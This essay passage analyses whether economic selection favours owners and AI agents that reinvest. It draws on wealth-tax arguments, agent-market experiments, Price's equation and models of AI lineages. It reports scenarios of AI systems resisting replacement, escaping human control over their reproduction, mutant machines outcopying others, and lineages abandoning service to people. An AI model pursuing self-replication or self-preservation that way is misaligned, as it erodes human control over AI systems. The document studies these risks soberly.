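In the growth example, a country that taxes its largest owners and lets the recipients spend the money grows at 40% a year, while its neighbour grows at 50%. If they start at the same size, the neighbour is twice as large after ten years and four times as large after twenty. If the return is 5% and the policy lowers growth by one percentage point, reaching the same ratios takes about 72 and 145 years. Bostrom adds that governments that foresee falling behind may drop the policy at once. The French rapporteur reasoned this way when he warned about departing fortunes, asking deputies to reject a tax because of what the rich might do after it passed.

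The argument against wealth taxes is strong when the revenue pays for consumption, but much weaker when the tax changes who owns capital. A government could put all the revenue into a public investment fund. If the fund earned as much as the taxed owners would have, the country would save and grow as much as before, and no private fortune would far outgrow the rest. Owners might still leave, so the government would need an effective exit tax. The government would also become a pure reinvestor, and voters would have to resist spending the fund. Bostrom worries that a singleton could become a permanent and oppressive regime, which would be far worse than high inequality.

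In September 2026 several AI companies faced a similar choice. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic made a unilateral commitment only to the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the aim and promised to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Admitting evaluators does little to weaken a company's position, whereas slowing down alone could weaken it greatly, so the order of the companies' promises is what one would expect from Bostrom's argument.

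### Saving as a race

Households could find themselves in the same position as Bostrom's countries, each afraid to consume while the others save. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models an economy in which people expect AI to replace all human labour at some unknown date. The wages then go to whoever controls the AI workers, and each household's share depends on its wealth on the day they arrive:

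share of AI labour ∝ (household wealth ÷ average wealth)^λ

The exponent λ measures how much wealth counts. If it is zero, everyone gets the same share. If it is one, a household that is 10% richer than average gets 10% more AI labour, and if it is four, 46% more. A unit of capital therefore has a value beyond the income it produces:

extra value of capital = chance that AI arrives next year × (λ ÷ household wealth) × discounted value of the future wages

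Only capital counts towards the share, so anyone who lends money instead of buying capital gives up this extra value and demands a higher interest rate to make up for it. Maresca calculates the one-year rate at the start of the race under two sets of forecasts, one from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and one from the forecasting site Metaculus, which puts more weight on an early arrival:

| λ | Cotra's forecast | Metaculus forecast |
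|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.05% | 3.07% |
| 1 | 9.85% | 16.34% |
| 2 | 10.50% | 17.70% |
| 4 | 10.87% | 18.51% |

Households begin by saving about 80% of output, which Maresca admits is extreme. Without the race, they would at first run down their capital because they expect to be much richer later. The race is a prisoner's dilemma. Every household saves to get ahead, but all are identical, so nobody's share changes and everyone consumes less than they would have liked.

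Because the households are identical, the model cannot show who would end up owning the most. It also holds the total amount of AI labour fixed, although in practice firms could build more. But it does suggest that if spenders see that their share of the future depends on their wealth at a certain date, they may save almost everything until then rather than fall behind reinvestors. Selection would then have little effect, because it depends on owners saving at different rates, and the richest at the start would stay the richest.

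A tax that reduced everyone's saving equally would let everyone consume more without changing anyone's share. In Maresca's economy it could therefore make people better off, which a tax on saving rarely does in economic models. But a country that imposed it alone would put its own citizens at a disadvantage. Citizens who were 20% poorer than foreigners when AI arrived would each get 20% less AI labour than a foreigner if λ is one, and 59% less if it is four.

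## Experiments with AI agents that earn, fail and are copied

Maresca's households save because they foresee what wealth will be worth when AI arrives, but selection doesn't require foresight. A strategy that brings in money can spread even if its followers don't know why it works, as long as they last longer or multiply faster than others. Researchers have begun to test this on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision.

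### Twenty agents and a sum

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) created a market of 20 agents that answered arithmetic questions. All ran on the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task. Each run lasted 25 rounds, and in each round all 20 agents got the same question, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

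Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting an answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer brought a fine of 500. In the other, errors cost nothing, but the agent paid one unit for each token (a fragment of a word) it produced. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the researchers removed it and picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random. They had the language model write a varied version of that survivor's prompt, which became a new agent. The agents had no memory, and nobody told them how the market paid or how they were doing, so they could not plan for it.

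The table gives averages over ten runs of each kind:

| | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 | Tokens per answer, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens charged | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

When agents were fined for errors, they had to be right 80% of the time to break even. One that was right 37% of the time lost about 215 units a round and went bankrupt after five rounds. When agents were charged for tokens, they broke even at 100 tokens. The average agent was still losing about 60 units a round at the end, and about two of the 20 agents went bankrupt each round.

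In the second market, selection for short answers also removed written working, even though nobody rewarded wrong answers. Agents that wrote out their working used more tokens and got more sums right (the correlation between the two was 0.82). By the final rounds, prompts in the first market included instructions to double-check calculations, while one in the second included the line "Silence is mandatory".

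The researchers used a neutral condition to test whether rewriting alone could have produced these changes. A model that rewrites prompts might make them a little more thorough each time, which would raise accuracy even if success had no effect on who was copied. In this condition there were no payments, and each round the researchers replaced two random agents with rewritten versions of randomly chosen ones. Accuracy rose to 67%. With only ten runs that could be chance, but it suggests that rewriting tended to make prompts more elaborate and accounts for some of the rise to 94%. Subtracting the whole neutral increase would overcorrect, because agents were replaced almost three times as often in the neutral runs as in the market with fines, which gave rewriting more chances to raise accuracy. The fall to 10% is clearer evidence of selection, because any bias towards more thorough prompts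 would have pushed accuracy up.

Chance alone can also leave a small population with few lineages. Every run began with 20 founding agents, and by the end of the neutral runs, in which no prompt had any advantage, an average of only 6.7 founders still had descendants. In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, the whole final population descended from a single founder. Chance can reduce the number of lineages among a small number of family fortunes in the same way.

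The experiment selected on accuracy and token use. It gives no evidence about reinvestment because the agents had nothing to spend money on. A large balance kept an agent alive longer but didn't lead to extra copies, and each new agent started with 1,000 units regardless of its parent's balance.

### What selection for reinvestment would need

In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin listed the requirements for natural selection: individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents, and some kinds leave more offspring than others. For selection to favour reinvestment among AI agents, the agents would have to follow different saving policies, and those policies would have to persist and pass to their copies. The agents would also have to keep what they earn, and the money they kept would have to bring them more copies or control over more of the economy.

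An equation that George Price published in 1970 shows how these requirements fit together. It divides the change in a population's average into two parts:

change in the average = effect of unequal growth + effect of imperfect copying

In symbols:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄ + mean(w × Δz) ÷ w̄

Here z is an agent's reinvestment rate, and w is the number of agents it turns into by the next year, counting itself if it survives. Δz is its successors' average reinvestment rate minus its own, and a bar marks an average over the population. The first term, the covariance Cov(w, z), is positive if agents that reinvest more also multiply more. The neutral runs of Pilgrim and colleagues made this term zero on average, leaving only the second.

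Suppose there are 100 savers, which reinvest all their income, and 100 spenders, which reinvest 80%. Each year, every agent earns half the cost of a new copy. After one year there are 150 savers and 140 spenders. The covariance between reinvestment rate and growth factor is 0.005, and the average growth factor is 1.45, so the average reinvestment rate rises by 0.005 ÷ 1.45, from 90% to about 90.3%.

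A copying error rate of one in thirty is enough to cancel that increase, provided that no spenders turn into savers. If five of the 150 savers are miscopied as spenders, there are 145 of each, and the average is back at 90%.

Owners' withdrawals can cancel the effect through the first term, the covariance. If the savers' owners take a fifth of their agents' income and the spenders' owners take nothing, both groups grow to 140 and the covariance is zero. If all owners take a fifth, the savers reach 140 and the spenders 132, so selection is slower but still favours savers. If all owners take all the income, neither group grows.

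However, an owner who withdraws an agent's income may invest it in something else. Selection among the agents then stops, but the owner's fortune grows as fast as before. The claim about who will own the most is about owners, and it does not require selection among the agents.

### Agents that can hold wealth

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) ran a more elaborate experiment in *Economy of Minds*, where agents' earnings decided which of them would be copied. The agents bid for the right to take the next step in solving a problem. The highest bidder acted, collected any reward for its step, and paid its bid to the agent that had acted just before it. An agent therefore made money by leaving the problem in a state that others would pay to work on. All agents could also owe a periodic rent. Agents with negative wealth disappeared, and wealthy ones produced altered copies of themselves.

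On a set of mathematics problems, a population of deliberately limited agents began at 15.9% accuracy. After training, the average run reached 43.9% and the best run reached 57.0%. The same model scores 51.9% when one agent works alone without those limits. Wealth led to copying in this experiment, but it worked more like a score than like capital, because a new agent began with a standard sum instead of a share of its parent's fortune, its bid never changed, and no agent could consume any of its wealth.

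Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, studied control over work rather than the copying of agents. Six agents operated for up to 25 days on energy they earned by solving cybersecurity problems, and had to stop if they ran out. Only three problems were available each day. In six worlds, the agents elected a leader to assign the problems. In six others, they held the same elections, but the system assigned the problems at random. Letting the winner assign problems raised inequality by 0.085, measured as the average of the Gini coefficients for work and energy. Elected agents also assigned more work to themselves.

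The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only twelve worlds. Also, control led to wealth in these worlds, while selection for reinvestment requires wealth to lead to control. A direct test would have to let agents spend money on something besides growth and use their savings to buy more copies.

### Who owns what an agent earns

An AI agent in the United States cannot own anything. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that expressly deny legal personhood to AI. Delaware, where many large American companies register, requires company directors to be natural persons. An agent's income therefore belongs to the person or company that runs it.

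Some lawyers see a way around this. Shawn Bayern has argued that a founder could set up a limited liability company, bind it to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving the program in charge of a company with no members. The arrangement would be fragile, because many states dissolve a company that has no members after a short grace period. Wyoming and Tennessee also recognize companies governed by an algorithm.

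Cryptocurrency lets agents control money without legally owning it, because whoever holds the key to a digital wallet can spend what is in it. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that agents use such wallets to rent computing time and hire other agents, and warns that without financial autonomy they will remain dependent on human sponsors. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) says that to be independent, an agent must expect to earn enough to cover the cost of its model, computing, storage and transaction fees. It describes two arrangements for an agent's copies. In one, each copy keeps all its revenue. In the other, each copy has a second wallet that it shares with the developer. If the developer took a fifth of the income through that wallet, a copy that saved the rest would grow no faster than the spenders in the example.

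Documented cases of AI agents that cover their own costs are much rarer than plans for such agents. *Self-Sovereign Agent* argues that they are feasible with existing technologies, but does not advocate building them. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) goes furthest, with servers that distribute files, rent new servers with bitcoin and pass their economic settings to their offspring. But its developers ran the software on replicas of the Bitcoin network and the hosting market, before any full-scale launch. In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in the company's office. The shop lost money, and Claude did not have to pay for its own computing.

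People also still decide which agents continue. Developers choose which models to release and retire, and customers choose which agents to keep paying for. An agent that earns well is more likely to be kept, but its savings do not guarantee that.

AI agents, then, mostly don't meet the preconditions for this kind of selection. Their instructions vary and are easy to copy, but the agents own nothing, and their earnings lead to more copies only if an owner wants more. Human owners already meet the preconditions, although persistence is still the one they meet least well. They have different saving habits, keep their earnings and use them to gain control of more assets.

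### How long firms last and what they pass on

Firms are the closest existing thing to an agent that can outlive its managers, but most do not last long. About half of new American businesses close within five years and about two thirds within ten, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In 2015, Madeleine Daepp and colleagues examined more than 25,000 listed North American companies and found that half of those existing at any time disappear within about ten years, whatever their age or industry.

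In the example of two equal fortunes, the pure reinvestor needed about 220 years at a 5% return to hold 90% of the total. At Daepp's mortality rate, about one company in four million would last that long. At a 50% return the reinvestor needs 22 years, and more than a fifth of companies would survive. Corporate mortality therefore seriously hinders selection among firms at today's returns, but only modestly in a very fast economy. It hinders selection among owners less, because many companies disappear when another company buys them, and their shareholders can put the proceeds into other shares.

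It is less clear how well a surviving firm preserves its policies. Michael Lemmon, Michael Roberts and Jaime Zender found in 2008 that firms with unusually high debts still tended to have higher debts than others twenty years later. Harry DeAngelo and Richard Roll replied in 2015 that most firms' debt levels change a great deal over such periods. Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar followed managers who moved between companies and found in 2003 that they took their habits of investing and borrowing with them, so a firm can lose a policy when the manager behind it leaves. Apple paid no dividends from 1995 until 2012, then became one of the world's largest payers of cash to shareholders.

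These studies are mostly about debt, so they provide little direct evidence about reinvestment. Still, the equation shows that even a low rate of loss can cancel selection for a policy. If firms changed their chief executive every ten years, and one new chief in three abandoned the policy of keeping all profits, about 3.3% of firms with the policy would lose it each year. That would cancel selection in the example with a 50% return. At a 5% return, a loss of about 0.5% a year would be enough.

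Software can copy a policy exactly, so accidental errors should matter less for AI agents. Deliberate changes may matter more, because even after an exact copy is made, an owner can rewrite the agent's instructions in seconds or move it to a new model that responds to them differently.

### Breeders and wild populations

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, that competition between companies and between armies would produce selfish AI systems. Organizations under pressure would hand over more decisions to the systems that perform best. Systems that gain influence and resist being replaced would spread, even if nobody intended it.

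Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI systems may meet the minimal definition of evolution by natural selection, but deny that this makes them selfish. They compare AI development to domestication. Breeders plan ahead and select for the traits they want, which may be docility and obedience. The more the process is directed by intelligent planning, the less it resembles evolution in the wild. Human Progress gives the example of dogs, which have evolved under selection for thousands of years and are mostly friendly because breeders did not tolerate aggression.

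The dispute resumed in April 2026, when Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published a paper on AI that can evolve. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment, according to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*. Stuff reports that they agree breeder-like control makes catastrophe less likely but fear that AI will escape it. In a statement, their institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, calls for absolute and complete human control over AI reproduction.

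In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Maarten Boudry calls blind selection a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, in software as much as in nature. He considers this worry better founded than the usual argument that any intelligent system will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. In a letter to the journal that July, he described present AI as domesticated and not yet a Darwinian threat. The three authors replied that the threat was too grave to leave to intuition.

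Boudry's view describes the present more accurately, because people still control which systems run. It is harder to say how long that will last, and two results suggest that breeding can go wrong even while people remain in control. In the market that charged for tokens, people wrote every rule and the population still became useless at arithmetic. Similarly, bulldog breeders wanted flat faces and got dogs that struggle to breathe. Breeders may also fail to recognize what they are breeding. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which machines can make either consumer goods or more machines. Some mutant machines copy themselves faster than they should, and buyers cannot reliably tell them from the rest. In every stable outcome of the model, the mutants take over and human consumption falls to zero.

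Whether AI agents come to serve themselves matters less than it seems to for the question of who will own the most. A breeder can select for growth as easily as for docility. Farmers have bred chickens that grow several times as fast as those of the 1950s, and this did not require the chickens to become selfish. An owner who wants the largest possible fortune will choose an obedient agent that reinvests everything on his behalf, while an owner who wants an income will choose an agent that pays out, and his stock of agents will grow more slowly. Boudry and Friederich have a good argument that AI agents need not end up serving themselves, but even if they are right, owners who spend will still fall behind those who reinvest, because the owners are also competing.

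Müller and his co-authors point out that, unlike animals, AI systems can pass on what they have learned and improve themselves by design. This could speed selection up. The second term of Price's equation, which worked against saving in the example, could then favour it. If agents that aim to grow notice that reinvestment works, spenders may become savers without any agent going bankrupt.

### When serving humans stops paying

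As long as AI systems depend on people, a lineage that puts everything into its own growth may not grow the most. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model this with lineages of AI systems that share the same technology. A lineage consists of many instances, each a fixed amount of computing. In each cycle of training and deployment, an instance either spends all its resources on replication, which makes it a pure reinvestor, or gives up a fraction of them to provide a service to people.

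Occasionally a shared failure, such as a fault in the common software or a cut in the power supply, hits every instance of a lineage at once. People then restore some instances and prefer those that have helped them. If people identify the helpers perfectly, the share of helpers that makes a lineage grow fastest in the long run is:

best share = (chance of failure ÷ cost of helping) − (1 − chance of failure) × (self-repair ÷ human repair)

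Self-repair is the number of instances the lineage itself can restore for each one hit by the failure, and human repair is the number people can restore. If the formula gives a value below zero, the best share is zero, and if it gives a value above one, the best share is one. With a 2% chance of failure per cycle, a service that uses 10% of an instance's resources and no self-repair, the best share is 20%.

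Suppose also that an instance putting everything into replication becomes 1.5 instances in a normal cycle, and that people can fully restore each helper. A lineage then grows by about 41% per cycle over the long run if a fifth of its instances help, and by about 34% if all of them do. A lineage of pure reinvestors grows faster than either until the first failure wipes it out. Here helping people works as insurance, like the payments between villages on different salmon rivers, and reverses selection for pure reinvestment.

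The insurance loses its value as the lineage learns to repair itself. In the same example, the best share falls to zero once self-repair is about a fifth as effective as human repair. Population growth can have the same effect without new technology. If people can restore only a fixed total number of instances, each one gets less help as the population grows. A lineage whose self-repair starts out 2% as effective as human repair reaches the one-fifth threshold after growing roughly tenfold.

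Lo and Zhao also find that a lineage gains by using resources for self-repair instead of serving people when self-repair gives more protection for the same resources. Suppose serving people uses 10% of an instance's resources, and people restore 95% of the instances that help them and, by mistake, 5% of those that don't. Helping then raises an instance's chance of restoration by 90 percentage points, which amounts to nine restored instances per unit of resources. The lineage should stop serving people if a unit used for self-repair restores more than nine instances, and should do no self-repair if it restores fewer. With a 5% chance of failure, about 45% of instances help when self-repair restores slightly fewer than nine per unit, and none help when it restores slightly more, although the lineage uses about 4.5% of its resources for protection in both cases.

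The switch is abrupt because the model treats the two kinds of protection as interchangeable. It also assumes each instance decides independently. If a lineage always acted as one, it could not spread its risk this way. Real people also support AI systems for many reasons besides past service, such as expected profit.

People may also get worse at judging which AI systems have helped. Checking takes effort, and everyone shares the benefit, so each person has a reason to leave it to others. In the model, people who check have fewer descendants unless they receive enough of the benefit. This change happens over human generations, and Lo and Zhao estimate that each one lasts as long as 25 to 120 AI cycles. Governments and companies could strengthen or weaken their rules much faster.

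### Companies run by AI agents

Companies that AI agents managed in their own name would come closer to meeting the preconditions. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes such a company, the "A-corp", to make it easier to assign liability. AI agents can copy themselves, merge and vanish, so a victim may be unable to identify which one caused the harm. An A-corp would have a registered human owner, but AI agents would run it. It could own property, sign contracts, and sue or be sued. A digital key would authorize each of its actions, and the managing agent could give other agents limited permissions, such as the right to spend up to $100.

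Arbel and colleagues expect selection among these companies. If a manager gives broad permissions to agents with different goals, the agents will spend the company's money on their own projects. When the money runs out, the company can no longer pay for computing, and its agents stop. The survivors should be companies whose agents work towards the same ends. This would select for coherence, but even a perfectly coherent company could pursue a goal that uses up all its profits.

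The proposal would nevertheless bring agents closer to the conditions for selection on reinvestment. The company would persist even if its owner replaced every model inside it, so its policy could outlast any one agent. It would keep its earnings in its own name and could spend them on computing to run more copies. Sellers would have reason to prefer registered companies, which they could sue. Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require agents that act in public to operate through such companies. An agent that copied itself outside the system would then have trouble buying the computing it needed.

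The precondition that agents keep what they earn would hold only as long as the owner allowed it. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner whose goals differ from his agents' might take all the assets as dividends and close the company. They suggest that the owner of a successful company might prefer to let his agents use some assets for their own goals, as a kind of salary. Like a feast or a dividend, such a salary would have to raise the company's return enough to cover its cost.

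Public registration would also make the companies easier to tax, and Arbel and colleagues suggest redistributing some of what the companies accumulate. A wealth tax on the owners would require the same ownership records.

Because every A-corp must have a human owner, selection would act on the combination of an owner and a managing agent. A thrifty agent would fall behind if its owner spent extravagantly, but if the owner withdrew nothing, it would grow as fast as an agent that owned itself, until the owner or an heir needed the money.
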